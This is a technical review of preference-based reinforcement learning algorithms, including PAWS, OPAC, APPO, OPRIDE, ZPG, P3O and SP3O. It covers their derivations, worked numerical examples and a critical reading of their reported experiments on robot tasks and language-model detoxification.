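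Taranovic and colleagues call the problem a distribution shift, because training uses segments while most methods then query the network on single steps. That description fits a Transformer, which takes the whole segment as input, so an isolated step is unlike its training inputs. A simple network that scores each step separately takes single steps as input in both cases. Its scores for those steps can still be wrong, because training never penalises errors that cancel within a segment.

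### Weighting whole segments

Let $p_D(\tau)$ be the distribution of recorded segments. PAWS searches for the distribution $p$ with the highest average advantage, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from $p_D$. This is the AC-REPS problem with segments in place of state-action pairs (Gerhard Neumann co-authored both papers). The solution again has exponential weights, $p^*(\tau)\propto p_D(\tau)\exp(A_\phi(\tau)/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature.

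The actor then has to reproduce this distribution as closely as it can. As in the policy gradient, the transition probabilities drop out, which leaves the objective

$$\max_\theta\sum_\tau\exp\!\big(A_\phi(\tau)/\lambda\big)\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

This is behaviour cloning with a different weight for each segment. As in AC-REPS, the sum includes both preferred and rejected segments. The advantage network scores behaviour in place of a critic, but PAWS trains it without bootstrapping and never needs the value of an action outside the data.

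PAWS drops the constraint that kept AC-REPS from simply putting more probability on good states. It relies instead on the scores actually being advantages, which don't give a segment a higher score for starting in a good state.

Because PAWS weights whole segments, the actor copies a bad action in a good segment as strongly as the actions around it. PAWS therefore avoids the credit assignment problem without solving it.

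### Effective sample size sets the temperature

A very large $\lambda$ makes all the weights nearly equal, so the actor imitates bad segments along with good ones. A very small $\lambda$ leaves only a handful of segments with any influence. PAWS measures this with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\big(A_\phi(\tau_i)/\lambda\big).$$

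If $n$ segments have equal weights, the result is $n$. If one segment has all the weight, it is 1. For three segments with advantages of 1, 0 and −1, the weights at $\lambda=1$ are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{4.09^2}{8.52}\approx1.96.$$

At $\lambda=0.5$ the weights are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, and the effective sample size falls to 1.31. The designer chooses a target effective sample size, such as 10% of the segments, and the algorithm searches for the $\lambda$ that meets it. As in AC-REPS, the arbitrary scale of the learned scores does not affect the weights.

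Taranovic and colleagues find this target more intuitive than a KL bound. The two are closely related, because the KL divergence between the weighted and the original data can't exceed $\log(n/n_{\text{eff}})$. A target of 10% therefore limits the divergence to about 2.3, and a target of 30% limits it to about 1.2. In the example with three segments, the limit at $\lambda=1$ is 0.43 and the actual divergence is 0.27.

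The best target depends on the amount of data. On three robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons, a 10% target performed best. With 50 comparisons, a considerably higher target worked better, presumably because 10% of so few segments is too little to fit a policy. Taranovic and colleagues suggest that an absolute number of effective samples might be a better target than a percentage.

### How PAWS performed

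The main tests used ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. For each task, the team trained an agent with SAC, saved four versions of its policy, ranging from poor to expert, and collected the same amount of data from each. The team used the expert's log-probabilities as advantages to determine which segment won each comparison, so the simulated evaluator matched the assumptions of PAWS.

The baselines included behaviour cloning, CPL, IPL and P-IQL, which here used learned advantages as its reward. They also included Preference Transformer, which scores each step in the context of the steps before it and then trains the policy with IQL. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, over the ten tasks, with ten runs per task.

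| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| IPL | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS, Transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 |

With 500 comparisons, PAWS has a clear lead. With 50, it is only about a point ahead of Preference Transformer, and both versions did worse than behaviour cloning at opening a drawer, pulling a lever and inserting a peg. PAWS used a 10% target throughout, and a larger one might have helped here. Each figure is the best smoothed score during training. In the listed settings, PAWS is evaluated every 250 updates and the baselines every 5,000, so PAWS may have had more chances to get a high score by luck.

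Even with 500 comparisons, PAWS succeeded much less often than the best policy in its data, which succeeded about 95% of the time. Only a quarter of the recordings came from that policy, and PAWS had to identify them from the comparisons.

On four locomotion tasks, one of the two PAWS versions had the best result for each budget. However, the version with the simple network scored 810 on HalfCheetah with 50 comparisons, while behaviour cloning scored 1,019, so the paper's statement that both versions beat every baseline is not quite right.

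Ten people also labelled 50 pairs each for two of the robot-arm tasks. On the door task, PAWS with the simple network succeeded 86% of the time and Preference Transformer 77%. On the button task, the better version of PAWS reached 57% and Preference Transformer 55%, a difference well within the noise.

In the most direct test of the main idea, the team kept the learned advantages and changed only the weighting. With 500 comparisons, segment weights gave an average success rate of 78% for both networks. Weighting each step by its own advantage reduced this to 67% for the simple network and 63% for the Transformer. The team also trained the Transformer on 64-step segments and then cut the segments into shorter pieces for the policy update. Success fell from 78% to 76% with 32-step pieces, 70% with 16-step pieces and 64% with 8-step pieces.

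Segment weights suited the data because each segment came from a single policy, so its quality was fairly even. Taranovic and colleagues expect step weights to do better when good and bad actions alternate at random, as in datasets that add independent noise to an expert's actions. They argue that their data is more realistic because it resembles, for example, data collected from people of different skill controlling a robot remotely. Within segments, the learned policies matched the expert only loosely. The rank correlation between the learned policies' and the expert's log-probabilities for individual actions averaged 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with step weights.

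### OPAC: a critic that leans towards the worst case

OPAC is an outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic method. Ren and Xie developed it first for data in which each trajectory has one numeric score, then for comparisons. It alternates between evaluating the current actor $\pi_k$ and improving it. The evaluation step chooses a critic $Q$ and a reward function $r$ together, by minimising

$$\sum_h\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[Q(s_h,\pi_k)-Q(s_h,a_h)\big]+\beta L_{\text{Bellman}}(Q,r)+\beta L_{\text{pref}}(r),$$

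where $Q(s,\pi_k)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actor's choices in state $s$, and $a_h$ is the recorded action at step $h$. The pessimism is in the first sum. If $Q$ is consistent with $r$, it estimates how much better the actor is than the policy that collected the data. Minimising it selects a critic under which the actor's advantage over that policy is small, while the other two terms keep the critic and the reward close to the data.

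For example, suppose there is one step, values must lie between 0 and 1, and the data contains actions A and B but never C. The comparisons imply that A is better than B by 0.4. The value of C appears only in the actor's average, so it is 0 at the minimum. Raising the values of A and B equally doesn't affect the comparisons, but it lowers the first term, because A and B make up all of the data and only part of the actor's choices. With $\beta$ large enough to hold the difference at 0.4, A ends up with a value of 1 and B with 0.6. The actor moves away from C because OPAC's critic gives it the lowest value, whereas an ordinary critic might have given it the highest by accident.

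The Bellman term requires the value of each recorded action to match the reward plus the value of what follows. With $y_h=r(s_h,a_h)+Q(s_{h+1},\pi_k)$, it is

$$L_{\text{Bellman}}=\sum_h\Big\{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s_h,a_h)-y_h)^2\big]-\min_g\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(g(s_h,a_h)-y_h)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

Subtracting the minimum corrects for the error caused by random transitions. If an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, the correct value is 5, but the squared error is still 25. No function $g$ can achieve a lower error, so subtracting the minimum leaves zero.

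OPAC improves the actor by multiplying each action's probability by $\exp(Q/\eta)$ and normalising, much like the exponential updates in earlier sections. After $K$ rounds, it picks one of the $K$ policies at random for each episode.

### Logistic regression in place of squared regression

With numeric scores, OPAC fits the reward by squared regression, using the loss $\mathbb E[(Y-\sum_h r(s_h,a_h))^2]$, where $Y$ is a trajectory's score. With comparisons, it uses logistic regression instead. The loss $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that the difference in predicted returns is multiplied by a constant $m$, which measures how consistently evaluators choose the better trajectory. The rest of the algorithm is the same in both cases.

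Squared regression determines each trajectory's return, while logistic regression determines only the differences between returns. The proof therefore measures the variance of the reward model's errors. An error that is the same for every trajectory has zero variance, and it is harmless because all trajectories have the same length.

PAWS and PEBBLE fit their scores to the comparisons without regard to the current policy. OPAC chooses a new reward function in every round, so its pessimism also accounts for uncertainty about what people want. When two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, the first term of OPAC's objective favours the one under which the current actor performs worse.

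### Why wrong step scores need not matter

OPAC's reward function also learns from totals, so its individual step scores are as ambiguous as those in PAWS. The theory gets around this because a policy's quality depends only on its expected total. Let $\bar g(\tau)$ be the error in the predicted return of a trajectory. Ren and Xie show that, for a policy $\pi$ and a data-collecting policy $\mu$,

$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[\bar g]-\mathbb E_\mu[\bar g]\big)^2\le H\,C(\pi)\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(\bar g).$$

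Here $H$ is the number of steps. The coverage measure $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all states, actions and time steps, of how often $\pi$ reaches the state and takes the action to how often $\mu$ does. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved an earlier inequality of this kind in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, with a factor of $H^3$ for the average squared error.

Suppose the data comes from a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, while the best policy always takes the first. At each step, the best policy is twice as likely to take the first action as the policy that produced the data, so $C=2$. Only one trajectory in $2^{20}$, about a million, has the first action at every step, so the data will probably contain none.

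Suppose the reward model overrates the first action by $d$ at every step. It then overrates the best policy by $10d$ relative to the average of the data. The recorded trajectories take the first action different numbers of times, so the errors in their predicted returns vary, with a standard deviation of $2.24d$. The inequality limits the error for the best policy to at most $\sqrt{40}\times2.24d\approx14d$. A large error for the best policy therefore requires the errors to vary across the recorded trajectories, and comparisons between those trajectories can detect this variation.

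This argument depends on the return being a sum. Ren and Xie also study tasks in which the score is 1 only if every step succeeds. For such tasks with 20 steps, their lower bound implies that any method needs at least 262,144 scored trajectories in the worst case to get within 1/8 of the best policy's success rate, even when $C$ is at most 2.

### What the bound assumes and guarantees

The guarantee for comparisons assumes that evaluators follow the Bradley-Terry model on total reward, and that both trajectories in each pair are independent samples from $\mu$. The set of candidate reward functions must contain the true one. The set of candidate critics must represent the values of the policies under consideration, at least approximately, and the result of one Bellman step using any candidate reward and any candidate critic. The evaluation step must find the minimum of its objective, which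 nobody can ensure for neural networks.

If the candidate sets are exactly right and there are at least as many rounds as comparisons, the gap between the best policy $\pi^*$ and OPAC's policy is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{1+\frac1{\alpha}}\left[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{c\,H\,C(\pi^*)}{n}}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants of the preference model. Only the best policy needs good coverage, since pessimism keeps the actor away from the rest. To halve the gap, one needs four times as many comparisons.

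Apart from the factor containing $\alpha$, the leading term is the same as for numeric scores. Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound for numeric scores and conclude that having one score per trajectory instead of a reward per step increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of $H$.

However, $\alpha$ also depends very strongly on $H$. It is $m^2/2$ times the smallest slope of the logistic function over all possible differences in return. With $m=1$, the factor $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$ is about 17 for 5 steps, 210 for 10 and 31,000 for 20. It grows this quickly because comparisons between very unequal trajectories give almost no information about how much their returns differ. For example, differences of 9 and 10 give probabilities of 0.99988 and 0.99995, and telling these apart would take a very large number of labels.

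If evaluators are less decisive on longer tasks, so that $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/H$, the factor grows only linearly in $H$, and the gap grows as $H^3$. The bound is also for the worst case, and data in which most pairs have similar returns should be easier to learn from. Still, the claim that comparisons are nearly as good as numeric scores holds only when $mH$ is moderate.

### APPO: pessimism as a game

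Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a similar algorithm, APPO, a year earlier and tested it with neural networks. They describe it as a game in which the policy maximises its margin over the data-collecting policy, while an opposing reward model minimises that margin but stays close to a reward model $\hat r$ fitted to the comparisons. Earlier theoretical methods optimised over the set of all rewards that fit the data well enough, which is intractable for neural networks.

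APPO needs no separate network for the opposing reward, because each critic implies one, as in IPL. In the practical version, the critic minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))-Q(s,a)\big]+\mathbb E\big|\Delta(\tau^0)-\Delta(\tau^1)\big|,$$

$$\Delta(\tau)=\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big].$$

The first term is the same pessimistic term as in OPAC, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $\Delta(\tau)$ is the sum of the TD errors along a segment, with the sign reversed. OPAC trains the critic to be consistent at every step, while APPO trains it only to make these sums agree between segments, so errors of +5 and −5 within a segment cancel. APPO also fits $\hat r$ once, whereas OPAC keeps adjusting its reward.

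The biggest theoretical difference is that APPO's guarantee requires the data to cover whole trajectories of the best policy, while OPAC's bound uses only the coverage of single steps. In the coin-tossing example, the relevant ratio for trajectories is about a million, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square. Kang and Oh cite an earlier lower bound as evidence that trajectory coverage is essential in this setting. That lower bound is probably compatible with OPAC's result, because the earlier work allowed rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, while Ren and Xie assume a sum of step rewards. APPO's theory makes the same assumption, so its stronger coverage condition may be a limitation of the proof.

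APPO's bound also covers unlabelled trajectories, which help the critic. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons but 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories.

Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight MetaWorld tasks. Averaged over the tasks, it succeeded 54% of the time with 500 comparisons and 56% with 1,000, while IQL with an ordinary reward model succeeded 49% and 51% of the time. Each method did much better than the other on some tasks. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time on a task where the arm presses a button behind a wall. IQL with the reward model almost always failed on that task, and IQL with the true reward succeeded 56% of the time. On a sweeping task, APPO succeeded 27% of the time and IQL with the reward model 87%. Pessimism in this form therefore does not reliably improve on a standard offline method.

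### OPRIDE: choosing which pairs to label

Sometimes the trajectories are fixed but people can still label new pairs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, look for the most useful pairs. They train several reward models on resampled comparisons and a value function for each. For two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, they select the trajectories that maximise

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau^1)-V_j(\tau^1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau^2)-V_j(\tau^2)\big)\Big|.$$

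Suppose $V_i$ gives two trajectories values of 10 and 2, while $V_j$ gives them 4 and 8. The result is $|6-(-6)|=12$, and a label would show which value function ranks them correctly. If the values are 10 and 8 under $V_i$ and 4 and 2 under $V_j$, the result is 0. The value functions still differ by 6 on each trajectory, but they predict the same preference, so a label wouldn't help distinguish between them.

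Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs to label by how much their reward models disagreed. Yang and colleagues object that this can use labels on parts of the task that a good policy never visits. Values are more directly relevant to learning the policy.

OPRIDE adds pessimism through the discount factor. It lowers the discount where the value estimates vary most within a batch, and values of 0.7 to 0.8 work best. If the next state has a value of 50, its contribution to the target falls from 49.5 at a discount of 0.99 to 35 at 0.7. This is pessimistic only if values are positive. With negative rewards, a lower discount would make uncertain actions look better, and comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

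With ten labelled pairs per task, OPRIDE had an average normalised return of 65 on ten MetaWorld tasks. The best baseline, which chooses queries by expected information, scored 57, and Preference Transformer scored 31. On a different set of seven tasks, Yang and colleagues kept OPRIDE's discount rule and varied only the method of choosing pairs. The average was 58 with random pairs, 57 with reward disagreement and 83 with value disagreement. Most of the gain from value disagreement came from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping.

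The theorem splits the policy's shortfall into one part that shrinks with more trajectories and another that shrinks with more labels. However, it applies to an idealised version of the method that runs selected policies to produce new trajectories for comparison, which is impossible offline.

Yang and colleagues also checked how much of the performance came from the labels. Offline algorithms can do well even with a wrong reward, because staying close to good data is often enough. On a pushing task, an agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, and OPRIDE scored 59.1. On the sweeping task, the scores were 29.0 and 78.5, so the labels made a real difference there. To avoid this effect, Kang and Oh used datasets on which constant or random rewards are known to fail.

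## SP3O: estimating the policy gradient from segment pairs without a critic

PAWS and OPAC must learn from existing comparisons. A method that can request new comparisons after every policy update needs fewer learned components, because evaluators can judge the current policy's behaviour directly. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes such a method, segment pairwise proximal policy optimisation, which has neither a reward model nor a critic. It borrows ZPG's idea of turning votes into return differences and P3O's idea of using a second sample in place of a critic.

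### Turning votes into a return difference

One answer shows which segment an evaluator prefers, but not by how much. If many evaluators judge the same pair and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the share of votes $\hat p$ for the first segment also shows the size of the difference. Inverting the logistic function gives the estimate

$$D=\sigma^{-1}(\hat p)=\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

Seven votes out of ten give an estimate of $\log(7/3)\approx0.85$, and nine out of ten give 2.20. Estimates from small panels are imprecise. With $M$ votes and a vote share of $\hat p$, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{M\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. For a 70% share, this is 0.69 with ten votes and 0.31 with 50.

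If all ten out of ten votes agree, inverting the vote share gives an infinite return difference. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) avoids this in ZPG by limiting the share to the range from $\Delta$ to $1-\Delta$ before inverting it. For the Bradley-Terry model, it sets $\Delta=\sigma(-H)$, where $H$ is the largest possible return, so a unanimous vote counts as a difference of $H$. In a task with 20 steps and rewards of at most 1, nine votes out of ten would give a difference of 2.20, and ten would give 20.

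Assmus and colleagues use the same inverse but state no rule for unanimous votes. Their robot experiments used 50 simulated votes per pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 50 votes are unanimous about half the time once the true difference reaches 4.3, so the problem must have come up. They also rescale the differences in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, which is impossible if one of them is infinite. The code presumably caps the differences, and the cap determines how much the clearest comparisons count. In their language-model experiment, they avoid the problem by setting $D$ to +1 or −1.

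### ZPG: comparing a policy with a perturbed copy

ZPG is a zeroth-order method, which means that it estimates a gradient from function values alone. It picks a random unit vector $v$ in the space of the policy's $d$ weights and moves the policy a distance $\mu$ along it. It then runs both policies and has evaluators compare $N$ pairs of trajectories, one from each policy. The gradient estimate is

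$$\hat g=\frac{d}{\mu}\Big(\frac1N\sum_n D_n\Big)v.$$

The actor moves towards the perturbed policy if that policy does better, and away from it otherwise. This update works with random transitions, where the DPO loss fails, and with any known formula that links returns to votes.

The weakness is that each update tests a single direction. The policy network that Assmus and colleagues used for HalfCheetah has about 5,700 weights, so the cosine between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about 0.01. Making $\mu$ very small doesn't help, because dividing by $\mu$ magnifies the errors in the votes.

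Zhang and Ying tested ZPG in the kind of GridWorld that Khorasani and colleagues later used for Dual-Feedback Actor. For each update, 1,000 simulated evaluators each judged the same 1,000 pairs, giving a million votes. ZPG's final policy had an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a reward model and 1.71 for Online DPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes Online DPO as sampling pairs from the current policy, having an annotator pick the winner of each, and applying the DPO loss to the pairs. Far fewer evaluators may be enough, since under a different preference model ZPG reached 2.13 with 1,000 evaluators and 2.02 with 100, a difference close to the margin of error.

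Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, replaced the inverse logistic function with the sign of the majority vote. This avoids infinite values and works even when nobody knows how returns translate into votes. On HalfCheetah, ZPG scored 1,734 and the sign version 1,589 when simulated evaluators followed the logistic model that ZPG assumes. When the evaluators followed a linear model, ZPG fell to 1,346 and the sign version scored 1,542. Using the size of the majority therefore seems to help only if the assumed preference model is right.

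### P3O: a second response as the baseline

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, kept the ordinary policy gradient and removed only the critic. Their method, P3O, samples two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt and uses each one's reward as the baseline for the other. Before clipping and importance weights, the gradient is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\nabla\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)\Big],$$

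which is what RLOO computes with two responses. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither this gradient nor the Bradley-Terry loss, yet a PPO critic has to learn such constants. Wu and colleagues prove that two reward models which differ only in these constants can lead to different PPO updates from the same initial critic.

In their tests, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57% of the time. Assmus and colleagues classify P3O as a method without a reward model, but the rewards in these tests came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. However, P3O needs only the difference between two rewards, which votes could supply instead.

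### One batch of segments for two policies

SP3O samples trajectories from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the most recent version of the actor, and cuts them into segments of $L$ steps. The derivation is easiest to follow for whole trajectories. For two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the difference in value is the average difference in return between a trajectory from one and an independent trajectory from the other. If both trajectories come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead, each needs an importance weight:

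$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)=\mathbb E_{\tau^1,\tau^2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[w_1(\tau^1)\,w_2(\tau^2)\,\big(R(\tau^1)-R(\tau^2)\big)\Big],\qquad w_i(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The starting-state and transition probabilities cancel in the weights. The formula requires that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has a nonzero chance of taking any action that the other two policies take. Cutting off an endless task after $H$ steps adds an error that shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^H$.

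Suppose a task has one step, with a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0. The reference policy takes each half the time, $\pi_1$ takes the good action 80% of the time and $\pi_2$ takes it 60% of the time. A quarter of the pairs have the good action first and the bad one second. Their difference is 1 and their weight is $1.6\times0.8=1.28$. Another quarter have the reverse order, with a difference of −1 and a weight of $0.4\times1.2=0.48$. The remaining pairs have a difference of 0. The average is $(1.28-0.48)/4=0.2$, which is the difference between 0.8 and 0.6, although neither policy produced the data.

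SP3O replaces the return difference with the estimate $D$ from the votes. It takes $\pi_1$ to be the actor and $\pi_2$ to be the actor as it was before the latest gradient step. Since $\pi_2$ is fixed, the gradient of the value difference is the gradient of the actor's own value. At the first step after new data arrives, all the weights equal 1 and the gradient is

$$\mathbb E\Big[D(\tau^1,\tau^2)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t^1\mid s_t^1)\Big].$$

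This is REINFORCE with the second trajectory's return as the baseline. SP3O also uses each pair in reverse order and flips the sign of $D$, which requires no extra votes.

P3O compares two responses to the same prompt, but SP3O's segments may start in different states. A segment that begins with the robot running at full speed will usually beat one that begins at a standstill, whatever the robot does next. This head start doesn't change the gradient estimate on average, because it is the same for every action the policy might take at full speed. It does make individual estimates noisier, and SP3O has no critic to reduce that noise by supplying a baseline for each starting state.

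### The clipped loss and long products of weights

To reuse each batch for several gradient steps, SP3O clips its weights in the manner of PPO. Let $\rho_k^1$ be the ratio of the actor's probability to the reference policy's at step $k$ of the first segment, and $\rho_k^2$ the same ratio for the previous actor in the second segment. The loss is

$$-\frac1{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\min\Big(D\prod_{k=1}^{L}\rho_k^1\rho_k^2,\;\;D\prod_{k=1}^{L}\mathrm{clip}(\rho_k^1)\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_k^2)\Big),$$

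where $N$ is the number of pairs and clipping keeps each ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

SP3O takes one minimum for the whole pair, whereas PPO takes one for each action, so SP3O's clipping protects less against large policy changes. Suppose $D=1$, the first segment has two steps with ratios 1.5 and 0.5, and the second segment's ratios are all 1. The unclipped product is 0.75 and the clipped product is 0.96, so the minimum is the unclipped one, and the gradient continues to raise the probability of the first action. That probability has already risen by 50%, whereas PPO would have stopped raising it at 20%.

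Clipping also doesn't stop the product from growing with segment length. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and both the actor and its previous version take one of them 60% of the time. Every ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8, so clipping changes nothing. The table shows the effective sample size as a share of the pairs, both for this case and for policies that take one action 52.5% of the time.

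| Steps per segment | Largest weight of one segment, 60% | Effective share of pairs, 60% | Effective share of pairs, 52.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 68% | 98% |
| 20 | 38 | 21% | 90% |
| 50 | 9,100 | 2% | 78% |
| 1,000 | about $10^{79}$ | practically none | 0.7% |

Short segments keep the weights manageable as long as the actor changes little between batches. On trajectories of 1,000 steps, even tiny changes to the policy leave very few useful pairs. Assmus and colleagues made five passes over each batch. When they replaced clipping with a KL penalty or used neither, results got worse on two of their three robot tasks and stayed about the same on the third.

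### The evaluator as critic

A short segment shows only a small part of what an action leads to. SP3O therefore assumes that evaluators score a segment by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the evaluator's own estimate of the return that the reference policy would earn from the last state and action onwards. The estimate may be wrong by up to $\nu$. This is bootstrapping with the evaluator's forecast in place of a critic's, which is why SP3O needs no critic network. If the reward is the same at every step and $\gamma=0.99$, the evaluator's forecast makes up 96% of the score for a segment of 5 steps, 83% for 20 steps and 61% for 50 steps.

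The main theorem depends on this forecast. It treats each segment as a short task of its own, which starts in one of the states the reference policy reaches after 0, $L$, $2L$ or more steps, with later starts discounted. The last step of this task pays $Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_L,a_L)$ in place of the ordinary reward. Write $J$ for the policy's value in the full task and $J_L$ for its value in the short one. If the actor equals the reference policy, then

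$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}\,\nabla J_L(\pi_\theta).$$

The proof shows that both tasks have the same action values, because the last reward accounts for all the reward that would have followed, and that both visit states in the same proportions. By the policy-gradient theorem, their gradients can then differ only by a scale factor. This factor is about 20 for segments of 5 steps and 2.5 for segments of 50 steps, but it doesn't matter in practice because SP3O rescales $D$.

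The equality is exact only for the first gradient step on each batch, and only if the evaluator's forecast is right. With a perfect forecast, single-step segments would be enough, and the evaluator would be comparing action values. In practice, Assmus and colleagues draw segments uniformly from the trajectories rather than discounting later ones, because they measure performance by total reward.

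SP3O's assumption about evaluators is presented as a compromise between partial return and the regret model of Knox and colleagues, which requires evaluators to know what an optimal policy would achieve. SP3O's evaluators have to predict only what the policy they are watching would achieve. But that policy changes with every update, and five steps of HalfCheetah last a quarter of a second, which gives evaluators very little to base a prediction on.

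Some departures from the assumption would be harmless. When transitions are deterministic, subtracting the starting state's value from the score gives the discounted sum of the current policy's advantages. Evaluators who corrected for an easy start would therefore leave the average gradient unchanged and reduce its noise. It would be more serious if evaluators judged by partial return alone, because the actor would learn to ignore what happens after a segment ends.

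### Choosing the segment length

Short segments rely heavily on the evaluator's forecast, while long ones yield fewer samples from the same amount of viewing. Assmus and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on the error in the policy's estimated value. If evaluators view $N$ time steps in total and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error is at most

$$\frac1{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

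With $\gamma=0.99$, lengthening segments from 5 to 20 steps doubles the first term and reduces the second by 14%. A larger viewing budget shrinks only the first term, so it favours longer segments.

The team tested this prediction on HalfCheetah with trajectories of 1,000 steps, segments of 5 to 40 steps, and six budgets between one sixteenth and twice that of their main experiment. Averaged over 4,000 random seeds, the best segment length rose steadily with the budget. The bound itself is less useful for picking a length because it concerns the policy's value rather than its gradient and assumes the algorithm observes numerical scores directly. It therefore leaves out the noise in the votes and the growth of the importance weights, which is another reason to keep segments short.

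### Robot tasks with simulated evaluators

The main experiments compared SP3O with P3O, Online DPO and ZPG on three simulated robots. Each run started from a random policy and made 100 updates, with ten new trajectories per update. SP3O compared segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, and the other methods compared whole trajectories. Assmus and colleagues varied the task length and plotted the reward per step, averaged over 100 seeds. The table shows how this reward changed as the task got longer.

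| Robot | SP3O | P3O | Online DPO | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | rose | flat | rose | fell |
| HalfCheetah | flat | flat | fell | fell |
| Swimmer | rose | fell | fell | fell |

On the longest tasks, at least one of the three versions of SP3O beat every other method on each robot.

The comparison gives SP3O an important advantage because the simulated evaluator computed $\hat Q$ from the rewards that the robot later earned in the rest of the trajectory. A label for a five-step segment could therefore reflect hundreds of later steps. Assmus and colleagues matched the methods by the number of time steps in the compared pairs, and argue that SP3O therefore gives the evaluator no extra information. But this count leaves out the later steps, which a person would have to guess at.

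SP3O also needs far more votes. With trajectories of 1,000 steps, P3O and Online DPO compared 45 pairs per update, which required 2,250 votes at 50 per pair. The same number of time steps yields 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments, so SP3O would need 112,500 votes per update and about 11 million in a full run. PEBBLE trained an agent to walk with 1,400 comparisons. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using AI feedback or a learned model of the evaluator's preferences. They note that the learned model could bring back the problems of a reward model.

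None of the baselines in these experiments had a reward model, so the results don't show whether removing it helps. The Sign-SZPO experiments did include PPO with a reward model, which scored only 9 on HalfCheetah and ended up worse than the policy it started from. But Zhang and Ying gave every method a single pair of trajectories per update. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward with a reward model and 700 labels, so the poor result was probably due more to that set-up than to the use of a reward model.

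### Making a language model less toxic

Assmus and colleagues also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. At each step, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. P3O and Online DPO compared the two continuations of each prompt, while SP3O split all the continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, even across prompts. The evaluator was Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. A sentence or continuation won if its score was at least 0.05 lower than the other's.

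After 2,000 steps, with five seeds per method, SP3O had lower toxicity than Online DPO at the same KL divergence from the original model, and about the same as P3O. With the maximum continuation length raised from 64 to 128 and 256 tokens, toxicity fell faster during training for SP3O and more slowly for the other two methods. One likely reason is that longer continuations contain more sentences, which gives SP3O more labels per step, while the other methods still get at most eight.

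This experiment tests the use of segments more than SP3O's estimator. The team averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of a sentence instead of summing them, which prevents the weights from exploding but means that they are no longer importance weights. They also kept the original model as the reference in the loss while sampling from the current one, because this gave a better balance between toxicity and KL divergence. The task is also easy for segment comparisons, because the evaluator can usually judge whether a sentence is toxic from the sentence itself and hardly needs to predict what comes next.
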